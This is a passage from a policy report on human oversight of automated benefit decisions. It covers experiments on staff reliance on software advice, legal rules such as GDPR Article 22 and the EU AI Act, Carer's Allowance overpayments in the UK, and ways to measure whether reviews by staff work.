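The warning made no measurable difference to how closely participants followed the software's advice, according to *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. Participants didn't follow either model very closely. Even when the software graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following its advice. The researchers therefore describe the participants as showing algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a computer's advice, rather than automation bias.

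The advice still changed whom professionals favoured. Those who decided alone tended to favour women, while those advised by the generic model tended to favour men. In a summary of the study, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

Both groups could see how the model had graded each of an applicant's characteristics, so an explanation and a warning together did not protect people from biased advice. A notice on DWP's screens that RTI data is sometimes wrong would probably do little either, because the official needs to see that this particular wage is wrong. Some participants also said in interviews that they lacked feedback on whether decisions had turned out well. A benefit agency could provide this feedback fairly easily by telling officials when an employer later corrects a wage they had accepted.

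### Experiments with benefits staff

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for benefits such as SNAP. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP rules, in most cases with a suggested answer from a simulated chatbot. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance, so they controlled how many were right.

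| Share of suggestions that were right | Caseworkers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Even fairly poor advice raised the average score, but on the easiest questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds. Caseworkers who would have got 75 out of 100 such questions right on their own would get only about 25 right after seeing wrong suggestions.

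Caseworkers also rejected correct suggestions. On the hardest questions, those who saw only correct suggestions scored 65 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for those who saw no suggestions. They could have scored 100 per cent by agreeing every time. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau". Telling staff to be more sceptical of software would therefore lead them to accept fewer wrong suggestions but reject more correct ones.

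The researchers asked participants not to look anything up, which limits how far the results apply to income checks. An official with Sarah's payslip could check the £1,900 against it instead of deciding whether to trust the figure, and should do much better than these caseworkers did. An official with only an "Approve" button would be in roughly the same position as the caseworkers. The groups were also small, and these caseworkers advise applicants rather than decide their claims.

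A trial in Colorado concerned an earlier stage, when adjudicators decide what to ask. If a claimant for unemployment benefit and their former employer disagree about why a job ended, an adjudicator writes follow-up questions to both. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) built a tool that suggests topics and drafts questions, which the adjudicator can edit or delete. They compared adjudicators using the tool, adjudicators working unaided and the tool on its own on real past cases, and the agency's quality assurance staff judged the results.

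Adjudicators who used the tool did no better than those who worked unaided in the same trial, and were no quicker, though the tool may have made their work more consistent. By the usual standards it would still have counted as a success, because adjudicators rated it highly and its questions were much better than those in the agency's historical files. If unaided staff in the trial also did better than the historical files, they may have taken more care because they knew someone would assess the questions, or had fewer interruptions. Agencies considering such a tool, including those in the US states now buying AI for SNAP, should compare staff who use it with unaided staff working under the same conditions, not with last year's cases.

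Staff can also respond to software in ways its designers did not plan. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) gave caseworkers in public employment agencies predictions of how long each job seeker would be out of work, to shift effort towards people at risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworkers still made the final decisions, and they changed their beliefs and behaviour, but not in the intended way. A risk score on a benefit claim might lead staff to demand more documents without making them better at finding errors.

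None of these experiments asked officials to check a payroll figure. An agency could run such an experiment by giving staff closed cases with a few wrong wages added. Half of the staff would see the calculated award first and half would see the payslip first. If the first group found 50 of every 100 planted errors and the second found 70, showing the award first would account for 20 more missed errors in every 100.

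### Green's argument, and some replies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) reviews 41 policies that rely on people to supervise government software. The policies assume that people can recognise and correct bad outputs, but Green argues that the evidence mostly shows they cannot. Requiring oversight then does harm, because it makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt and shifts blame from the agency that chose the software to the official who approved the result.

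He proposes that agencies should have to justify the software before using it and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a chance to examine the agency's justification. Walter (2023) argues similarly in a policy brief on the EU's draft AI law that governments should use human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the specific case.

Michigan reversed 44 per cent of the fraud findings in which staff had been involved, which gives some support to Green's pessimism about people's ability to catch errors. But much of the research he draws on is about predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and a judge has no document that shows whether a risk score is right. His pessimism applies less strongly to income checks, because an official can check Sarah's wage against documents, as long as the official gets them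 and has time to read them.

His point about legitimacy fully applies here. If Australia's DHS had hired people to approve each Robodebt calculation, the debts would have been just as unlawful, but ministers could have told Parliament that an officer had checked every one.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban accept that oversight cannot fix a bad system, but still think it improves results and reduces harm. To address oversight's weaknesses, they propose involving more people and starting earlier, so that claimants and front-line staff can object before an agency buys the software. This is largely compatible with Green's proposal. A claimant paid every four weeks could have told DWP's designers what would happen to her award, which an official reviewing a single month would probably not notice.

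Oversight can also be defended on grounds other than catching errors. *Better together*, an article on fairness under the EU's AI law, treats accountability and empathy as part of the purpose of human oversight. A claimant may reasonably want a person to hear her explanation and take responsibility for the answer, and that has some value even when the answer is no. But it would be little comfort to Sarah if the person who listened to her couldn't change the £275.

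### A discretion that the software left out

In Australia, staff had the legal authority to depart from an automatic result, but the software gave them no way to do so. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, people must complete set activities in return for income support. If someone fails to do so, an official decides whether they had a reasonable excuse. After a change in the law in 2022, officials who found no reasonable excuse still had to consider whether to cancel the payment.

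The software did not include that second decision. Once it recorded a failure, it cancelled the payment, as iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* explains. Officials did not make the decision either, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the software had both "constrained decision-makers from exercising their discretion" and led to this failure.

This happened partly because the government had not intended the new law to require changes to its systems, and because people wrongly assumed that the officials who drafted it knew how the software worked. The error began in April 2022 and went unnoticed until September 2023, when outside lawyers found it while advising the employment department on something else. The department took almost another 10 months to pause the cancellations. The law also required a safeguard to ensure that jobseekers who used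 digital tools were treated fairly, but more than three years later the safeguard did not exist.

These cases were about missed activities, but the same fault could easily arise in an income check. The discretion to move a late-reported wage helps Jennifer only if the official's screen has a way to move it and the software keeps the wage where the official put it when calculating the next award. An agency can look for discretions missing from its software by listing every choice the regulations give staff, then asking a staff member to show where in the system they would make each one. Repeating this whenever the law changes would have been an easy way to find the Australian error.

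### Errors that staff make

An official who can overrule the software can also replace a correct figure with a wrong one, or correct a payment and forget to update the record behind it. The second mistake is common at the US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays retirement and disability benefits. Its staff can issue a "critical payment" when someone is in dire need or a monthly benefit has not arrived. The agency's inspector general examined a random sample of those issued in the 2023 financial year.

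Staff handled about 44,000 of the critical payments accurately and about 27,000 inaccurately, making more than 28,000 errors, according to SSA OIG's *Employees Did not Accurately Process 38 Percent of Critical Payments* (2026). The auditors estimate that about 8,100 of these errors led to improper payments totalling US$12 million, or roughly US$1,480 each, because staff had not adjusted the beneficiary's record properly. About 10,500 people received an annual benefit statement with the wrong total because staff had not adjusted the record by hand after issuing a replacement cheque. Another agency using those statements to check someone's income could find a discrepancy that Social Security staff had created.

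Universal Credit staff could make a similar mistake with Sarah. Suppose an official manually pays her the missing £495 but does not record that it belongs to June. When her employer then corrects its report, the software recalculates the award as £770 and pays the £495 again, leaving Sarah with an overpayment.

The 38 per cent figure covers critical payments, which are urgent and unusual, so it is not an error rate for manual work in general. The audit did not compare staff with software on the same cases, and many of the errors did not lead to a wrong payment. But reviewers of income discrepancies also deal with cases that ordinary processing has failed to handle, often in a hurry, so it would be unwise to assume they do much better.

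SSA OIG recommended clearer guidance and stronger controls, and the agency accepted all seven recommendations. A warning that someone has already made a manual payment for June would help the official and cost almost nothing. Requiring a manager to approve every correction might also catch some mistakes, but it would delay payments and give staff another reason to leave the software's figure alone. Checking a random sample of approvals and corrections afterwards would reveal errors in both without favouring either choice.

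### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as a cut in benefits. It makes exceptions for explicit consent, some contracts, and decisions that national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards. A government can therefore legislate for automatic benefit decisions if it protects claimants' rights.

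Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an agency to avoid the article by having someone click "Approve". In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it ruled that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. A benefit decision may therefore still fall under the article if the official almost always accepts the software's figure.

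The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". The rules permit most such decisions but set tighter limits on those that use sensitive data, such as health information. An organisation that makes a significant automated decision must tell the people affected and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

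Ordinary Universal Credit awards are automatic, so these safeguards should matter to claimants like Sarah. The RTI dispute and the formal decision under regulation 41 are ways to provide them. Ben's experience seems hard to reconcile with these safeguards, since his work coach would not act on his bank statement. The act does not list what an official must look at for human involvement to be meaningful, though ministers can make regulations on this. Reading £275 from the screen and confirming it would be unlikely to count as meaningful involvement.

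Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk AI system to design it so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias, a novelty that *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines. Suppliers must enable overseers to remain aware of this bias, though the Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests that awareness may have little effect. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article expressly guarantees overseers enough time, or protection from a manager who dislikes their corrections.

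The high-risk category includes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. The duties for these systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

Much of the software described so far would not count as AI under the act, even in an EU country. The act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. Data protection law does not depend on whether the software counts as AI.

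| System | Rules on automated decisions | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator that applies a fixed taper and allowance | Apply if no official has a meaningful part in the decision | Probably not AI |
| Machine-learning score used to choose claims for review | Less clear if the score only starts a review; apply if it in effect decides the claim | Probably high-risk |
| Language model that drafts questions for staff | Probably do not apply, because staff decide | AI; whether it is high-risk depends on its influence on the decision |

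Robodebt's averaging and Universal Credit's treatment of Danielle Johnson's wages would both fall in the first row. For errors like these, claimants depend on data protection law and the benefit rules themselves.

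## Staffing the follow-up and measuring its results

Once Sarah's case reaches the front of the queue, an official with her payslip and the authority to use it could correct her award in about an hour. If an agency receives 10,000 alerts a month and its staff clear 6,000, the queue grows by 4,000 a month. After a year, 48,000 alerts are waiting, which is eight months' work.

If staff open the oldest alerts first, one that arrives at the end of that year will wait eight months, or nearly 35 weeks. In that time, an overpayment of £80 a week grows to:

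£80 × 52 × 8 ÷ 12 ≈ £2,800

An official who opened the alert after a fortnight would have found a debt of £160.

At one hour per alert and 1,600 working hours a year, the agency would need 30 more people to stop the queue growing, and 60 more to clear it within a year. Hiring them may still be cheaper than waiting. If a fifth of the 48,000 alerts are real overpayments of £80 a week, the debts in the queue grow by £768,000 a week. At £40,000 each, 30 extra officials would cost £1.2 million a year. The agency would eventually recover some of the debts, but from people who had already spent the money.

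### The alerts that DWP left unexamined

The main UK example of this problem is Carer's Allowance, a benefit for people who spend at least 35 hours a week caring for someone with a disability. It pays £86.45 a week in 2026–27. Carers may have a job if they earn no more than £204 a week after tax, National Insurance and certain expenses. The limit is a rough check that they have enough time to provide the care.

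Carers must report changes in their earnings. As a second check, HMRC sends DWP an alert when its payroll data suggests that a carer may have earned too much, and DWP staff decide whether there has been an overpayment. In December 2024 the government asked Liz Sayce to find out why so many carers had nevertheless run up debts. Her *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (2025) found that DWP had examined only about half of the alerts between 2019 and 2024.

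Lack of staff was only part of the reason. DWP had set financial targets for the alert system and used an algorithm to pick the alerts likely to reveal the most overpayment. It could meet those targets by following up half of the alerts. Sayce later told MPs that this made sense if the only aim was to recover money, but called it "such a narrow perspective" (Work and Pensions Committee, *Carers benefits beyond the Sayce Review*, 2026).

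A target for money found can also reward delay, even if no one intends it. At the 2025–26 weekly rate, an overpayment adds £83.30 to the total if staff catch it after one week and £4,331.60 if they catch it after a year.

One in five carers who worked while receiving Carer's Allowance had an earnings-related overpayment detected between 2019 and 2024. The real share may be higher, because staff did not review every alert. Total Carer's Allowance debt, including debts with other causes, rose from £150 million in 2018–19 to £250 million in 2023–24, and the number of people in debt rose from 80,169 to 136,730.

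DWP got quicker at finding overpayments. The average new overpayment fell from £1,471 in 2019–20 to £988, or about three months' benefit, in 2023–24. But in 2023–24 DWP found 339 overpayments of more than £10,000, each of which must have built up over at least two and a half years.

### How a few pounds became thousands

Universal Credit falls gradually as earnings rise, but Carer's Allowance stops completely for any week in which the carer earns more than the limit, a rule known as the cliff edge. Lanyon (2026), in *End to carer's allowance cliff edge announced in Autumn Budget 2026*, gives the example of a carer whose pay rises from £204 a week to £204.01. Over the year, she earns 52p more and loses £4,495.40 in Carer's Allowance.

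Suppose a carer earns £5 a week too much and her alert waits 35 weeks. She has earned an extra £175 and owes £3,025.75. DWP often adds a £50 civil penalty for failing to report the change. In 2024–25, 46 per cent of DWP's civil penalties went to people on Carer's Allowance. Sayce told MPs she was surprised that nobody in the department had questioned this figure.

Some of these debts arose partly from how DWP divides its work. About 70 per cent of people who receive Carer's Allowance also claim Universal Credit or another means-tested benefit. Universal Credit falls by £1 for every £1 of Carer's Allowance, so a carer on both who has to repay Carer's Allowance has usually received too little Universal Credit. But the two computer systems do not exchange this information, and she has to ask for the arrears herself. If she doesn't know to ask, she may repay £3,025.75 when she owes much less.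 She could also get a penalty for not telling the Carer's Allowance unit about a wage she had already reported to Universal Credit.

### The guidance on averaging earnings

A carer whose pay varies might not be over the limit. Regulations from 1996 let DWP average a carer's earnings if they fluctuate and have changed more than once. If the work follows a recognisable cycle, staff can average over one full cycle. Otherwise they can use five weeks, or another period that gives a more accurate weekly figure.

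The government's website told carers that DWP might average their earnings, but did not say over what period. Many carers assumed that a busy week and a quiet week would balance out. But in 2020, DWP issued guidance that restricted averaging so tightly that staff described the practice to Sayce as "vanishingly rare". She found the guidance inconsistent with the regulations.

She also heard of employers who pay staff for four weeks, then four, then five. The table shows a carer on this cycle who earns £190 a week, when the weekly limit was £196. It assumes that DWP treats each payment as a month's pay, multiplies it by 12 and divides by 52.

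| Weeks worked | Pay | Weekly figure | Against the £196 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | £760 | £175.38 | Under |
| 4 | £760 | £175.38 | Under |
| 5 | £950 | £219.23 | Over |
| All 13, averaged | £2,470 | £190.00 | Under |

She never earned more than £190 in a week. Without averaging, she would have to repay five weeks of Carer's Allowance (£416.50). Back pay could have a similar effect. One government department paid a carer arrears from a pay rise in a lump sum, and DWP counted all of it in the month she received it.

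Tribunals had disagreed about the regulations for years. After a 2012 case, DWP averaged earnings only for future periods. In 2023 another judge decided that averaging was not necessarily ruled out for past periods. DWP sometimes accepted defeat at a first-level tribunal because an appeal risked an Upper Tribunal ruling against its general approach, which would have bound it in similar cases. In those cases, the carer who appealed kept her money, but others with the same earnings pattern gained nothing.

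Robodebt averaged earnings when the law required fortnightly figures, and DWP refused to average them in cases where the law allowed it. Extra staff following their instructions would not have corrected either mistake. If DWP had examined every alert under the 2020 guidance, it would have stopped many real overpayments earlier, but it would also have billed more carers for money they did not owe.

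### Reassessing ten years of debts

The government accepted 38 of Sayce's 40 recommendations at least in part, and began reassessing old cases on 13 April 2026. It now says the guidance was wrong from 2015, five years before the version Sayce criticised most. The reassessment covers overpayments between 10 April 2015 and 2 September 2025, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments*.

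*Government to accept key recommendations of Sayce review on Carer’s Allowance* reports 212,000 earnings-related overpayments in England and Wales for which DWP still has records, affecting 185,000 carers. Ministers expect about 25,000 carers to have a debt reduced, cancelled or refunded, according to UK Parliament's *Progress on responding to the recommendations from the Independent Review into overpayments* (2026). If that estimate is right, most of the debts were correct under the rules, or at least were unrelated to averaging.

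The exercise has £75 million of funding over three years, or £375 for each of the 200,000 cases, although it is unclear whether the money also has to cover refunds. Having an official ask about the pay pattern before raising each debt would probably have cost less.

For some older cases, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has deleted the records under data protection rules. Those carers, who may have thrown away their payslips, will have to come forward through an online form. The form is expected in November 2026 at the earliest, according to Richmond Carers' *Carer's Allowance Reassessment* (2026). If DWP cancels an overpayment because of averaging, it will also refund any related penalty. DWP's *Views sought to transform benefit paid to carers* (2026) adds that refunds will not count as savings when DWP assesses other benefits.

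DWP is still collecting the debts while it reassesses them. In a February 2026 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Carer's Allowance* (2026), Timms defended this as balancing fairness to carers with the department's duty to taxpayers. The Work and Pensions Committee asked DWP for the costs and benefits of making demands that it might later have to cancel. Pausing collection would have delayed repayment in most cases, where DWP expects the debt to stand, but it would have spared about 25,000 people from paying money they may not owe.

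On 19 October 2026 Timms told an MP that most carers did not need to do anything and that DWP would contact them if it needed more information. His answer, in UK Parliament's *Carer's Allowance* (2026), did not include the number of cases staff had finished, and no count seems to be public. DWP has promised to report its progress to two parliamentary committees every six months.

New debts should be smaller. According to Sayce, by March 2026 DWP had committed to examining every alert and had cleared its backlog. It has also piloted text messages to carers who may be close to the earnings limit. In the Budget of 28 October 2026, the government announced that a taper would replace the cliff edge from 2030–31, reducing the benefit by £1 for each £1 earned over the limit. The carer who earned £5 a week too much for 35 weeks would then owe £175. She would still gain nothing from extra pay above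 the limit until she had lost the whole allowance, which at current rates would happen when she earned £290.45 a week.

### A backlog and a missed pattern in New Zealand

Two failures at New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development in 2026 show why it matters whether an agency is slow or is applying a bad rule. A law change required many people on benefits to confirm their circumstances every year. More of them reported changes than the ministry had expected, and more replied by post. Staff could not process the forms in time, and payments stopped for people who had done what the ministry asked.

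The Otago Daily Times reports that the ministry's review found 2,460 people had lost main benefits worth more than NZ$800,000 in total this way. Another 11,990 had lost supplementary payments such as help with rent. The software also emailed people to warn that their payments would stop, which made the queue worse because many then contacted the staff who were already behind with the forms.

The other failure concerned the Winter Energy Payment, which helps with heating costs. Ministers had intended to exempt pensioners' payments from the annual check, but the officials who prepared the law left out the exemption. The ministry wrongly suspended payments to 16,720 pensioners and veterans.

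A staff member raised the problem on 30 April, and other staff and clients did the same over the next three months. The ministry told them that the system was working as the law intended, which was "technically correct" on the wording of the law. It treated the complaints as separate cases, and senior leaders did not hear about the problem until 13 August, 105 days after the first report.

More staff could have prevented most of the first failure by reading the forms sooner. They would have done little for the pensioners, because an official who checked a suspended Winter Energy Payment against the law would have found the suspension correct. Someone had to look at the complaints together and ask whether Parliament had intended the suspensions.

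Managers also need different records to detect the two problems. They can see a backlog in the number of cases that arrive and leave each week and in the age of the oldest case. To find a pattern, staff have to record the reason for each complaint, and someone has to look for reasons that recur across offices. A simple rule might be to send a policy lawyer any problem that five officials report in a month. The safeguard needed for the backlog was to stop the software from suspending anyone whose form had arrived but was still unread.

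The Department for Work and Pensions left half the Carer's Allowance alerts unexamined. It also went years without acting on penalty figures and lost appeals that were signs of a faulty rule.

### Measures that show whether follow-up works

An agency that counts only completed reviews and money saved would miss most of these failures. It would detect more of them with six other measures, which require little more than consistent records and a regular sample.

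| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found per review | Reviews that find a wrong payment, divided by reviews completed | Rises if staff choose only the obvious cases |
| Wrongful adverse actions | Cuts, suspensions and debts that a later check shows to be wrong, as a share of all of them | Too low if it counts only people who appeal |
| Underpayments found | Number and value, separate from overpayments | Low if the alerts look only for undeclared income |
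| Time to correction | Days from the first wrong payment until the claimant has the right amount | Too short if it leaves out open cases |
| Repeat errors | Share of corrected cases with the same error again within six months | Hidden if staff record each correction as a new case |
| Errors missed | Wrong payments in a random sample of claims that staff did not review | Too low if the sample gets a quick check |

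No measure is safe to use alone. In Victoria's case, the same deduction returned every month. DWP could have recorded five successful corrections, averaging 5.4 days each, and only the count of repeat errors would have shown that nobody had fixed the fault.

The random sample takes the most work. Suppose staff review 10,000 of an agency's 500,000 claims and find 2,000 errors. Experienced reviewers then check 1,000 of the other claims, chosen at random, and find 30 errors, or 3 per cent. That implies about 14,700 errors among the 490,000 claims that staff did not review, so the staff reviews found about 12 per cent of the total. With a sample of this size, the true number missed could easily be from 10,000 to 20,000. The agency should also sample the claims that staff reviewed and passed, because reviewers also miss errors.

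The overpayment rate also depends on whose payments are in the denominator. DWP estimates that earnings-related overpayments were 1.3 per cent of all Carer's Allowance spending in 2024–25, according to an answer on Parallel Parliament. But only about 16 per cent of recipients have a job. If they receive a proportionate share of the spending, around 8 per cent of what DWP pays them is an overpayment.

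Agencies often fail to record the information they would need to measure results. The New Zealand ministry at first could not say how many people had lost benefits, because the information was in individual client files. An MP asked DWP how many earnings-related Carer's Allowance overpayments it had passed to its debt collectors between January 2025 and March 2026. The minister Andrew Western replied that the figure was not readily available, partly because DWP does not record the reason for overpayments that it does not try to recover. Sayce wants the department to record whether each overpayment comes from averaging, expenses, back pay or a new job. Had it recorded these causes earlier, someone might have noticed the averaging problem before 2025.

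### What the SNAP error rate counts

In the United States, every state draws a random sample of this kind each month from the households it pays through SNAP. State reviewers use interviews and documents to work out what each household should have received, and federal reviewers review some of the cases again to check the state's work.

The payment error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by the benefits paid. If a state pays US$100,000 to the households in its sample, with US$8,000 too much in some cases and US$2,000 too little in others, its rate is 10 per cent. The US Department of Agriculture's national rate for the 2024 financial year was 10.93 per cent, of which 9.26 points were overpayments and 1.67 were underpayments.

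Route Fifty's *Visibility into worker performance is key for states to reduce SNAP error* lists staff mistakes, honest mistakes by households, and deliberate fraud as sources of error, so the SNAP error rate does not measure fraud alone.

Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a state with an error rate of at least 6 per cent will have to pay 5 per cent of its benefit costs. The share rises to 10 per cent at an error rate of 8 per cent, and to 15 per cent at an error rate of 10 per cent. The charges start in October 2027, with later dates for some states with very high error rates.

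A small rise in a state's error rate can sharply increase its bill. If a state pays out US$1 billion a year and its error rate rises from 7.9 to 8.0 per cent, it has made another US$1 million of errors, but its bill rises from US$50 million to US$100 million. Chance alone could move a sample estimate of the error rate by 0.1 percentage points.

The rate leaves out errors below a small dollar threshold. It also leaves out households that the state wrongly refused or removed, because the sample contains only households receiving benefits. States review refusals and closures separately, and those results do not affect the charge. An official can therefore protect the rate by refusing a doubtful application, even if the family qualifies. The rate also does not show how long people waited or how many gave up.

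In the Route Fifty commentary, John Maynard of SAS argues that random samples miss patterns in the work of individual officials. He recommends using software to assess every active case at least once a month. SAS sells such software, but he has a point about sample size. A state that samples 1,000 cases and employs 1,000 eligibility workers has about one sampled case per worker.

A worker with complicated cases would get more flags, whether or not the payments were wrong. If managers judged workers by those flags, workers might protect themselves by asking every applicant for more documents. A state that bought the software would still need the random sample to find out how often the flags were right.

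### Testing what human review adds

None of these measures can show on its own what staff have achieved. If errors fall after an agency hires reviewers, the cause might be better payroll software, a change in the rules or lower employment. To isolate the effect of review, the agency needs to compare reviewed cases with similar cases from the same period that staff did not review.

A backlog makes a randomized comparison fairly easy to arrange. An agency that receives 10,000 alerts a month and can clear only 6,000 will leave 4,000 waiting no matter which ones it picks. It could review the urgent cases first and choose among the rest by lottery. Among the rest, the reviewed and waiting groups would then be alike except for the review. DWP lost this opportunity with Carer's Allowance because it picked the most promising half of the alerts, and the other half would have had different results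 anyway.

After three months, experienced reviewers would blind-check 1,000 cases from each group. If they found that 12 per cent of payments were wrong in the waiting group and 7 per cent in the reviewed group, the review would have removed 5 errors per 100 cases, plus or minus about 2.6. The reviewers should count wrongful cuts and underpayments separately. The agency should not take adverse action against anyone in the waiting group without a check. If the first check finds an error, staff should correct it immediately.

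Even this would not isolate the effect of an official's review, because many carers might correct their own records after an automatic text message. A better trial would have three groups: one with no contact, one that receives a text message, and one that receives a text message followed by an official's review. The difference in results between the last two groups would be the effect of the review. If it were small, the agency could use text messages for simple cases and keep its staff for cases involving irregular pay.

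Some changes, such as new training or a new screen, affect a whole office, so managers cannot easily apply them to only half of each worker's cases. They can instead introduce the change in stages and use a lottery to decide which offices go first.

| Offices | January to March | April to June | July to September | October to December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | Old process | New process | New process | New process |
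| Second group | Old process | Old process | New process | New process |
| Third group | Old process | Old process | Old process | New process |

Between April and June, analysts would compare the first group with the other two. Benefit rates change for all three groups in April, so the annual increase would not distort the comparison. Every office would eventually get the new process, which may make the lottery easier to defend to staff and claimants.

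A staggered trial needs many offices, because with only three, one good manager could account for the result. The agency should also publish in advance which outcomes it will measure. Otherwise, if the new process saved no money and made corrections no faster, the agency could report only that staff had completed more reviews.
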